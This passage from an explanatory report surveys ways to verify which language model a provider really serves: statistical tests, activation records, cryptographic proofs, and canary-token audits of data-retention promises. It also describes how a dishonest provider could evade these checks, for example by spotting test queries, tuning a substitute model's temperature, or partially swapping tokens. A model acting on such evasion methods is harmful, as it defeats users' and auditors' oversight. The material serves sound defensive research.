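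| Zhang and colleagues | A different model | 10% | 80 | One trusted endpoint | 0.30 (mean, without the hardest pairs) |
| *API-TAIL* | A different model | 10% | 200 | 16 to 19 configurations | At least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings |

In one direct comparison, *API-TAIL* recalibrated the discrepancy test and the rank test to tolerate the same honest configurations. With 200 requests, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution. The discrepancy test did no better against 25% substitution in a separate trial with ten answers per prompt, as in its original design. The adaptations were *API-TAIL*'s own, so the tests' inventors might have got better results. Still, the result makes sense, because a test that tolerates more honest variation also leaves more room for cheating.

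### Why an honest rerun gives a different result

A tester who has the weights can rarely confirm which model is answering by running the same query again and checking that the answers are identical. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found no exact match over 100 queries, even with deterministic decoding, which removes the random choice of words.

The differences come from rounding. A processor keeps only a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which it adds values can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other users' queries the server is handling. In some models, other users' queries can even affect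 which parts of the network process a given token.

Most of these errors are tiny, but one can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the text then continues differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one query 1,000 times on the model Qwen3-235B with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. The same lab showed that special software can make runs identical on fixed hardware. That would make checking trivial, but providers use many kinds of processors and their own software, and few would give these up to make auditing easier.

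In practical methods, the tester therefore runs the provider's finished text through the model instead of regenerating the answer, and checks at each position whether the provider's numbers or words are close enough to the tester's own. This prevents one changed word from spoiling the rest of the comparison. It is also faster than regenerating the answer, by up to 100 times according to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers.

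### Checking the model's internal numbers

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps a small record of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider packs the 128 largest activations in the last layer into 258 bytes. Storing all of that layer's activations would take about 262 kilobytes. The provider records the largest values because rounding affects them least.

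The tester recomputes the activations and compares them with the record. A computer stores each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a string of digits. The test fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, or if the digits differ too much on average. Honest runs on different processors and software disagreed on at most 28 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67 disagreements, and using a different model produced at least 125.

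With these limits, TOPLOC made no errors of either kind in its tests. The perfect score is unsurprising because Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same error statistics, but the wide gap between 28 and 67 is reassuring. The margin for 8-bit weights is much smaller, and they think the method may detect 8-bit weights reliably only when the provider and the tester use the same hardware and software. They also concede that a provider can generate the text with a small model, run the large model over that text once, and submit a valid record.

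SVIP is for users who cannot run the model themselves. A platform that has the weights trains two small networks for the advertised model. The provider uses the first to compress the model's activations for the query, and returns the compressed activations with its answer. The user feeds them into the second network, which predicts a fact the user already knows about the query, such as which words it contains. The prediction should be correct only if the activations came from the advertised model.

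A provider can easily cheat the simplest form of this scheme by calculating numbers that produce the right result without running any language model. Sun and colleagues found that this attack worked 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore adds a secret that the provider does not know. Ong and colleagues object that a provider might obtain a secret by signing up as a customer.

In tests on five models, SVIP wrongly rejected 3.49% of honest results on average and accepted fewer than 3% of results from smaller models. (Sun and colleagues call the first figure the false-negative rate, but in a test for cheating it would usually be called the false-positive rate.) They calculate that testing 30 queries brings both error rates below one in 100,000. This assumes the provider cheats on every query, and one that cheats on only a tenth of them would be much harder to catch. The activations reflect how the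 model processed the query, so they don't by themselves show which model wrote the reply.

### Checking the words against a shared seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, tests the text a model produces. To choose each token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. Common software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all the noise values. If the provider and the tester agree on the seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched.

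For the rest, the method measures how badly the provider's token lost. If ℓ is the model's score for a token, g the noise, and T the temperature, the gap is

(ℓ + T·g for the tester's token) − (ℓ + T·g for the provider's token).

A small gap means a near tie that rounding could have decided, while a large one suggests the provider computed something else. With Llama 3.1 8B, about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15 in honest runs, whereas a 4-bit copy had a gap above 1 for about one token in 100.

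A single token is too little evidence, so the tester averages the gaps over many. Karvonen and colleagues report an AUC, the probability that a batch from the altered model scores worse than one from the unaltered model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For 4-bit weights, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, or perhaps a page of text. A tester who wants at most 1% false alarms needs closer to 1,000 tokens for the hardest of the three models. Subtler changes take more tokens to detect, roughly 1,000 to 5,000 if the provider keeps the full weights but stores the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits.

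This works much better than tests that use only the text, which have trouble detecting quantisation even when it affects every answer. It also catches a provider that generates text with a cheaper model and then runs the advertised model over it, because the cheaper model would not have produced the same words as the advertised model with that seed.

Someone still has to decide which differences are innocent. For one model, Hugging Face's widely used software library produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the library out of their main set of honest configurations and say that the choice is ultimately the user's.

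They also tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Most providers do not let users set a seed in a known way, so the researchers set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and SiliconFlow's to the 8-bit one, as each company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older hidden instruction, which probably explains much of the difference. It would have been hard to distinguish this cause from a cheaper model by testing the text alone.

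A result based on thousands of tokens covers a batch of answers, so it can't show the hospital that the right model read a particular patient's scan. TOPLOC and a related method from Karvonen and colleagues, which also records activations, can check a single answer, but neither shows which model wrote it. All of these methods also require whoever runs the check to have the model's weights. If the diagnostic model is a trade secret, the provider must either check itself or trust an outside auditor with a copy, unless it uses a cryptographic proof.

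### Providers that recognise a test

All these results assume that the provider does not recognise the test queries and save the advertised model for them.

A provider can easily recognise many of these tests. Sun and colleagues note that it can keep a list of well-known benchmark questions. The discrepancy test sends the same prompt about ten times, and IRIS asks for strings of random digits, which few ordinary customers do. Queries at temperature zero also stand out, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the full model only for those. They consider such checks useful for finding honest mistakes, but not for catching a provider determined to cheat.

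A provider can also disguise the substitute model. One simple check measures how likely the answers are, on average, under the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the temperature of a quantised copy until its average matched the advertised model's. Zhang and colleagues cite a stronger attack, GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to pass tests that identify models by their characteristic behaviour.

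One defence is to make test queries look ordinary. The rank test and *API-TAIL* both work with everyday prompts and need only one answer to each, so the provider can't spot them by looking for repeated prompts. The tester should also spread the queries over time and over several accounts, since a burst of 200 requests from a new customer is suspicious whatever the prompts are. These measures make the tests harder to recognize, but the tester can never be sure that the provider hasn't recognized them.

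It is safer to wait until the provider has answered before choosing which queries to check. In the system *INTELLECT-2* describes, each computer submits a TOPLOC record with every batch of answers, and the project then checks a random selection of batches. Operators receive rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. They cannot know in advance which batches the project will check, so they have a reason to be honest about all of them.

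Checking a small sample of answers is enough to detect large-scale cheating. If the tester checks each answer with probability c, a provider that cheats on k answers goes undetected with probability (1 − c)^k, provided that the check never misses. When the tester checks one answer in 100, a provider that cheats 300 times has about a 5% chance of going undetected, while one that cheats only ten times has a 90% chance.

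Random checks of this kind use real traffic, so the hospital must let the auditor see a sample of its patients' queries. The provider must keep the records, accept a seed, or do both.

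## Cryptographic proofs that the advertised model made the prediction

A cryptographic proof can show that the advertised model produced a single answer, and the user can check it without the weights or the hardware to run the model. Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Statistical tests need many answers, and the other methods that can check a single answer need a copy of the weights.

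### Checking a matrix product

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a server multiplies A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] and claims that the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. In a check that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, the user picks a random vector r, here (1, 2), and multiplies each matrix by it:

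- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), so A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two results match, as they must if C = AB. If the server changes the 19 to 20, Cr becomes (64, 143) and they no longer match.

A wrong product can still pass. If the server sends (21, 21) as the top row instead of (19, 22), the errors of +2 and −1 cancel, because 21 + 42 is also 63. The vector (1, 1) would reveal the mistake by giving 42 instead of 41. The user must therefore choose r at random, and only after the server has sent C. If each entry of r can take p values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, because once the other entries are fixed, at most one value of the last entry makes the errors cancel. Repeating the check k times lowers this bound to 1/p^k.

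Multiplying two n × n matrices the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while the check on their product takes 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications versus 50 million. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) makes a similar reduction inside a proof. When an a × n input is multiplied by an n × b weight matrix, the size of the proof task grows with n(a + b) instead of nab, and the provider can reuse the part that concerns the weights.

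Freivalds' check is not enough to verify a whole network, because the user would need the weights and the server would have to send the results of every layer.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, published in 1992, lets a server prove the value of a very long sum to a user who computes almost none of it. The sum must add up a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1.

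The polynomial g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy equals 0 at (0, 0), 2 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) and 6 at (1, 1), and these values add up to 9.

1. The server claims that the sum is 9. It adds g over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7x + 1. The user checks that the values of 7x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
2. The user picks a random x, say 4. Since 7 · 4 + 1 = 29, the server must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 29. It sends g(4, y) = 8 + 13y, and the user checks that 8 + 21 = 29.
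3. The user picks a random y, say 3, which gives 8 + 13 · 3 = 47. The user then computes g(4, 3) directly, gets 47, and accepts.

If the server had claimed a sum of 10, it would have needed a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 8x + 1. That line meets the true one, 7x + 1, only at x = 0. For any other choice of x, the server has to defend another false claim (33 instead of 29 at x = 4), and so on until the user computes g directly and detects the error. In each round, the server avoids detection with probability at most d/p, where d is the degree of the polynomial and p is the number of values the user can choose from.

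Every extra variable doubles the number of terms but adds only one round, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

Matrix products suit the sum-check protocol because each entry is a sum of products. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that sum-check and GKR, a protocol built on it, work well for layered calculations such as neural networks. The user starts with a claim about the network's output. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about one random point in the previous layer, and so on back through the network until the remaining claim is about the query, which the user knows.

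### SafetyNets and its special networks

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) applied this method to neural networks. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite the system as an efficient form of verified computation. The server returns its predictions, and the two sides then exchange random numbers and polynomials much as in the example.

SafetyNets works only for networks that consist of additions and multiplications. Ordinary networks also apply an activation function after each layer. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which no simple combination of additions and multiplications can do. SafetyNets squares the numbers instead, so the provider has to train a network specially for it.

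The resulting networks had three or four layers. They classified 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly on the MNIST test set and scored 75.22% on the TIMIT speech recognition task, which Ghodsi and colleagues called state of the art. They also reported that the method required little computation from the client or the server. But a modern language model has dozens of layers and uses functions more complicated than ReLU.

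Sum-check is also a problem when the weights are secret, because at the end the user has to evaluate a polynomial that depends on them. A hospital could not do that for a diagnostic model whose weights are a trade secret.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

In a zero-knowledge proof, both sides know the query and the answer, but only the provider knows the weights. The provider proves that it knows weights that match a published commitment and produce the answer from the query. Most recent systems use zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that require no interaction between provider and user.

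The provider first commits to the weights. A plain fingerprint of the file is not enough, because the provider must later prove facts about the weights without showing them. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the provider encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, builds a Merkle tree, in which each node is a fingerprint of the nodes below it, and publishes the top fingerprint. At the end of sum-check, the user needs the value of the weights' polynomial at a random point. The provider states this value and reveals a few random positions of the encoded weights to support it, so the user can finish the check without the weights.

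Each proof opened this way leaks a little information about the model's weights. Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. FlashProve, the prototype in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), masks the openings with random numbers. Its commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of queries.

The provider then has to convert the network to exact arithmetic. Proof systems work in a finite field, using whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, as hours wrap around at 12. The model normally uses fractions whose rounding depends on the hardware, so the provider quantises it to whole numbers and fixes one rule for every rounding step. *JSTprove* (2025) automates the work from quantisation to proof for convolutional networks, which are often used on images.

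A dishonest provider could exploit wraparound. The numbers 5 and 5 + p are identical in the field, so a proof could accept one where the real calculation gives the other. Sable's prime p is 2,130,706,433, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach a quarter of it. Solberg therefore limits every intermediate value so that none wraps around. Older systems such as zkLLM avoid the problem with much larger primes, which make each operation slower.

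Activation functions no longer require special networks, because the provider can use lookup tables to prove it computed them correctly. For ReLU on 8-bit numbers, the table lists 256 input-output pairs, including (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The provider proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

One way to do this, called LogUp, compares two sums of fractions. Suppose that, after each pair has been combined into a single number, the table contains 1, 2 and 3, and the provider used 2 twice and 3 once. For a random number α,

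1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3) = 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3).

The left side has one fraction for each value used, and the right side has one for each table row, multiplied by the number of times that row was used. If the provider had used 7, which is not in the table, the left side would contain 1/(α − 7) with no matching fraction on the right, and the two sides would differ for nearly every α. But p copies of 1/(α − 7) add up to zero in the field, so a provider that used the false value exactly p times would go undetected. For a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion weights, a Sable proof makes 720 billion lookups, over 300 times p, so Sable splits them into 726 chunks with fewer than p lookups each.

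The user supplied the random numbers in the sum-check example, but here the provider generates them by taking a fingerprint of everything it has written so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The proof then becomes a file that anyone can check at any time. However, a dishonest provider can retry in private until it gets numbers that let a false proof pass, so the probability of success per attempt must be tiny. For Sable it is about 2⁻¹⁰³, so a provider that tried 2⁶⁰ times would have a chance of around 2⁻⁴³.

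A model with 32 billion weights produces about 600 billion intermediate values for a 16,384-token text, more than the computer's memory can hold. Sable works through the model one layer at a time and recalculates values when it needs them again, instead of storing them all.

The user's software recomputes the fingerprints, checks the sums for each round, and compares the revealed positions with the published commitment. It must also confirm that the proof is for this query. In Song's design, each request includes a fresh random number from the user, so a provider can't resend an old answer and its proof.

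A flaw in the proof system could allow a false proof to pass verification. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's main security guarantees in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that they did so because Claude had helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The Lean proofs cover the protocol, but the team relies on ordinary testing for the programs that implement it.

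### Proving time, proof size and checking time

Early systems could handle only small models. In 2021, zkCNN used the sum-check protocol for image networks. By 2024, zkLLM could prove a prediction by a language model with 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is meant to guard against providers that deploy smaller models to cut costs. It takes about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove a prediction by GPT-2, which has only 124 million weights.

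The table compares zkLLM with two systems from November 2026. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. A MiB is about 5% larger than a MB.

| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights? |
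|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion per token) | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | No |
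| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion (3.3 billion per token) | 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s | No |

FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single graphics processor, and users can check the proofs on an ordinary processor. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. Constantin mentions only one earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Solberg compares models of different sizes by dividing proving time by the number of tokens and the number of weights used per token. By this measure, zkLLM's largest published run takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the improvement over zkLLM comes from faster hardware, and Sable saves work by not hiding the weights. FlashProve hides them with about the same proving time per weight, but it covers at most 1,024 tokens per request. Sable's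 longest text has 16 times as many. At that length, the model's attention step accounts for about half of the proof, because its work grows with the square of the text's length.

Sable's figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are 6 to 11 times as high as FlashProve's. The proof has to cover the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights even though each token uses only a tenth of them.

Producing these proofs still takes much more computation than running the model. FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as running the model normally. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software for the whole-number model, or about 90 times as long as a fast commercial-style service with 8-bit weights. At 2.50 dollars per processor-hour, a Sable proof for a 4,096-token query costs 6.4 cents. A hospital that sent 900 such queries a day would keep one processor busy almost around the clock, at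 a cost of about 58 dollars a day.

The provider can spend less if users demand proofs for only some answers. When proving takes 50 times as long as answering, proving one answer in 100 adds about 50% to the computing bill. As with recomputation, the user should choose at random which answers to check, after receiving them. But the hospital again lacks proof that the right model analyzed a particular patient's scan, unless it always requests proofs for the most important diagnoses.

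Checking a proof takes the user little effort, although a 135 MiB file is awkward to attach to a page of text. Solberg expects a better-written program to check a Sable proof in a few seconds. He also plans to shrink the file with a second proof that the checking program accepted the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* already uses proofs whose size does not depend on the number of layers. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, so many machines can work on the proofs at once, and its checker takes about 22 milliseconds for a 12-layer model.

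Companies have also begun to sell such proofs. Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding and claimed to have made zero-knowledge proofs practical. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company calls its benchmarks alpha results from a single H100 processor and limits texts to 16,000 tokens. For contrast, noze also cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core. At that rate, proving an answer of 1,000 tokens would take almost 42 hours.

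### Proofs about a whole-number copy

Sable and FlashProve prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which sometimes gives different answers from the original. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the ordinary 16-bit model on Wikipedia text, and the two chose the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An ordinary 8-bit copy agreed with the 16-bit model at 95.5% of positions.

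The loss was smaller on benchmark tasks. Sable's version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% against 88.6% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. About a third of the difference on Wikipedia text came from storing intermediate values, the attention step's queries and keys, at 8 bits. Storing them at 12 bits would help but would exceed the limits that stop numbers from wrapping around.

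FlashProve's version picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

A provider can therefore serve the whole-number version, so that the proof covers the real answer, but then the doctors must test that version. Or it can keep serving the original and prove the copy's computation, but then an honestly computed answer will sometimes have no valid proof. Song points out that this second option also leaks information, because whether a proof exists depends on the model's hidden intermediate values. Someone who sends enough queries could learn about those values from the failures alone.

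Proofs also differ in how much of the answer they cover. According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks one token by default, the most likely one after a given stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but less strictly. Neither setting checks the random choice of tokens, and if the provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply.

Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which depend on a seed the provider cannot pick. Like Token-DiFR, it therefore catches a provider that generates an answer with a small model and then runs the advertised model over the text.

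### Proving only a sample of the work

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is designed to avoid the whole-number copy. The provider runs its normal software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. It then commits to the record and proves that a random sample of blocks was correct to within normal rounding error. Each block starts from its recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next.

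The sample is small because the system is designed to catch only large-scale cheating. If half of the work is bad, each randomly chosen block has a 50% chance of exposing it, and a sample of 105 misses it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song takes three such samples, 315 in total, to cover different parts of the work. These samples are enough even if the provider can retry 2⁶⁴ times.

Under the default setting, a provider can substitute just under half of the tokens in every answer and still produce valid proofs. Song argues that doing so requires keeping both models in memory and saves at most half the cost. That may deter a provider that only wants to save money, but a hospital would not want a cheaper model to write 49% of a diagnosis. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 samples and multiplies the work of proving by 6.6.

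Some shortcuts change the output by no more than normal rounding error. For example, a provider can ignore the parts of a long text that the model gives almost no attention. In Song's measurements on a small Qwen model, a provider that knew exactly what to drop could skip 12 to 15% of the computation on texts of 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000. Because the answer barely changes, these shortcuts matter more for billing than for a patient.

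FlashProve-Next is also much less developed. It took 450 seconds of processor time to prove an answer from a model with only 0.6 billion weights, using a weaker setting with 153 samples.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and revealing a value takes less than 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. The method relies on both cryptography and what the paper calls "separability" (roughly, that different computations produce recognisably different values). The provider must also show the user the weights along the path, which it may be unwilling to do if its model is secret.

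### What the provider still learns

The provider still sees the user's query even if the proof hides the model's weights from the user, because it needs the query to compute the answer and again to make the proof. A hospital that wants every diagnosis proved may lose some privacy, since the provider has to keep the patient's record until it finishes the proof. Proofs over encrypted queries exist, but they combine two techniques that each take a lot of computation.

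If the model's maker publishes the commitment, the hospital can check each proof against it, however many companies handled the answer. A gateway can then no longer swap the model unnoticed, although it too can read the query. Anthropic's reasons for its work include routing services that substitute cheaper models and attackers who tamper with a model's output on its way to the user.

### Linking the commitment to a tested model

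A proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but the hospital needs to know whether its doctors tested those same weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) makes the same point about outside evaluators, whose results may not apply to a modified version of the model.

Anyone can easily establish the link for an open model by downloading the weights, repeating Sable's conversion to whole numbers, and computing the commitment. If the model is secret, the provider can prove that a reported score came from running the committed model on a stated set of test cases, which Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing.

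*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024) has the provider publish a proof of the model's score on such a test. A user can later challenge the provider to show that an answer came from the same weights. The paper demonstrates this on simple statistical models, image networks and small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

For a hospital, the test might consist of 1,000 past cases with known diagnoses. If each case filled 4,096 tokens and the provider proved them four at a time, Sable's price of 4.4 cents per case would bring the total to 44 dollars. The provider would only have to do this once for each version of the model. (This uses Sable's costs as a guide, since a secret model would need a system that hides the weights.)

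A valid proof of a high score can still mislead, because the provider could have trained the model on the test cases if they were public. The hospital can prevent this by choosing cases the provider has never seen and sending them only after the provider has published its commitment and can no longer change the weights, but this reveals 1,000 patients' records to the provider.

Alternatively, the evaluation can run on hardware that signs a statement of which software it ran and signs the score together with the commitment.

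The provider should publish one commitment for everyone. Otherwise, it could show evaluators one model and the hospital another. If it adds hidden instructions to users' queries, it should commit to those as well, as Song's system requires. Updating the weights changes the commitment, so the provider can't do it secretly. Somebody still has to test the new version before the hospital can rely on the old results again.

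## Who can read a query, and tests of promises not to keep it

A provider that proves its answers correct can still read every query. Most users rely on the provider's promise not to store or share their queries. Several other companies can usually read them too.

### The path of one query

Suppose a doctor sends a patient's case notes to a diagnostic model through a gateway.

| Where the notes are | Who can read them |
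|---|---|
| The doctor's computer | The doctor, the hospital's administrators, and any program that can read the screen or the browser |
| The connection to the gateway | Nobody on the way, although the network operators can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets |
| The gateway | The gateway company, which decrypts the notes before it passes them on |
| The provider's first server | The provider, and any traffic-filtering company that decrypts connections on its behalf |
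| The memory of the machine that runs the model | The provider's administrators, and often the cloud company that owns the machine |
| Logs and stored samples | Engineers, staff who investigate misuse, courts, and anyone who steals a password to the storage |
| Subcontractors | The staff of each company to which the provider forwards the notes |

The answer returns by the same route, so the same people can read the diagnosis.

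A gateway can alter a query as well as read it. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, summarises a study of 428 services that route requests to language models, 28 paid and 400 free. No model provider enforced a cryptographic check that would reveal changes made along the way. One paid service and eight free ones inserted malicious code.

A provider may also send the query to another company. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic alleged that the two Chinese companies had routed sensitive user data to its Claude models. If the allegation is correct, users' data reached a company they had not chosen.

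Subcontractors do not always receive users' queries. In November 2025, Mixpanel, which analysed web traffic for OpenAI, discovered that an attacker had exported some of its data. OpenAI said the data included limited details about some of its API users, but none of their requests.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Providers commonly keep queries for a while. OpenAI's standard API terms, for example, have allowed it to store them for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store queries and answers after processing them.

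Large customers usually sign a data-processing agreement as well. The provider typically agrees to use the data only as the customer instructs, name its subcontractors, report breaches, and delete the data when the contract ends. A hospital could sue a provider that broke these terms, but only if the hospital found out.

Zero data retention (ZDR) usually has an exception for misuse. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and may keep a flagged image for review even if the customer has ZDR. Anthropic's ZDR terms have allowed it to keep flagged exchanges for up to two years. A hospital could set off such a filter by accident, for instance with a photograph of an injured child.

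Some features also need storage. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, OpenRouter keeps uploaded files until the user deletes them or closes the account. In its documentation, OpenRouter has not counted a prompt held temporarily in a provider's memory for reuse as "retained", so endpoints that do this can qualify for zero data retention (ZDR).

Courts can override a promise to delete queries. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said that its obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The order did not affect API customers with ZDR, since OpenAI had no stored copies of their queries. Deleting queries after 30 days gives weaker protection than never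 storing them, because a court can order a provider to preserve any queries it still holds.

A user can't check from the outside whether a provider keeps these promises, because the model returns the same answer whether or not the provider stores a patient's record. A provider also can't easily prove that no copy exists. An auditor can inspect the logging settings, but the provider may change them afterwards. An audit may also miss an intruder whom the provider has not noticed.

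Users of the OpenRouter gateway can restrict a request to ZDR endpoints or exclude providers that may store data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that turning off training in the account settings does neither, because it excludes only providers that train on queries.

Some governments prefer to keep sensitive data away from these services. The same article describes guidelines from Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, that bar staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI. Staff may use closed models on government premises once officials confirm that the environment is secure. In mainland China, a 2023 regulation forbids providers from unlawfully retaining records that can identify a user, but it covers only services offered to the public there.

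### The Dragos study

Canary tokens let an outsider test some of these promises. The tester puts a unique fake secret in a query and watches for anyone who uses it. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance for the financial industry, recommends this to detect leaks from hosted language models.

The security company Dragos ran by far the largest known test of this kind from July to November 2026. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the researchers planted canary tokens in about two million prompts and found that three providers had been breached and that zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings had been ignored. The tokens were web links, passwords, references to private code repositories, and keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the team put each token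 in only one prompt, sent that prompt to only one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use the token.

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the intrusions until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the most detail about the largest breach. During a few short windows in late October, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in its own request, and the attacker stole every request. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran. The attacker was therefore probably copying traffic as it arrived, so the provider's rules about storing finished queries made no difference.

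Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers were marked ZDR. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the three providers at once, since a single rented server used secrets from both. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, considers a privacy setting useless once an attacker has got in.

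Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the test requests. The inference is reasonable, especially for the provider that lost every test request in those windows, but the planted secrets can't show how many customers the copying affected.

Other people read prompts without breaking in. One marketplace sends requests to the reseller with the lowest price. Some resellers there turned on ordinary request logging and collected whatever their customers sent. These resellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Dragos did not name the marketplace or connect it to OpenRouter.

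Customers could reach this marketplace without knowing it. One of the keys used by the French seller had passed through a different routing service, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. That service has since told Dragos that it had stopped. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify, and one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A hospital using such a seller would have had no assurance of confidentiality or integrity.

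The study's most extensive finding concerned a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos at first left unnamed. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two thirds. The privacy settings therefore gave no visible protection, although the marked and unmarked requests may have taken different routes. The same software opened links from prompts sent to American companies that resold the lab's models, so those prompts, or at least their links, had reached the lab too.

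### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter had sent customers' requests to some of these providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published three days after Dragos's findings, announced that the company had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, and notified all potentially affected customers. It also stated that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

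OpenRouter did not name the three providers it removed or say that they were the three Dragos had found breached. The 125 endpoints included some that the researchers had not flagged, which OpenRouter dropped as a precaution, so the figure is not a count of broken promises.

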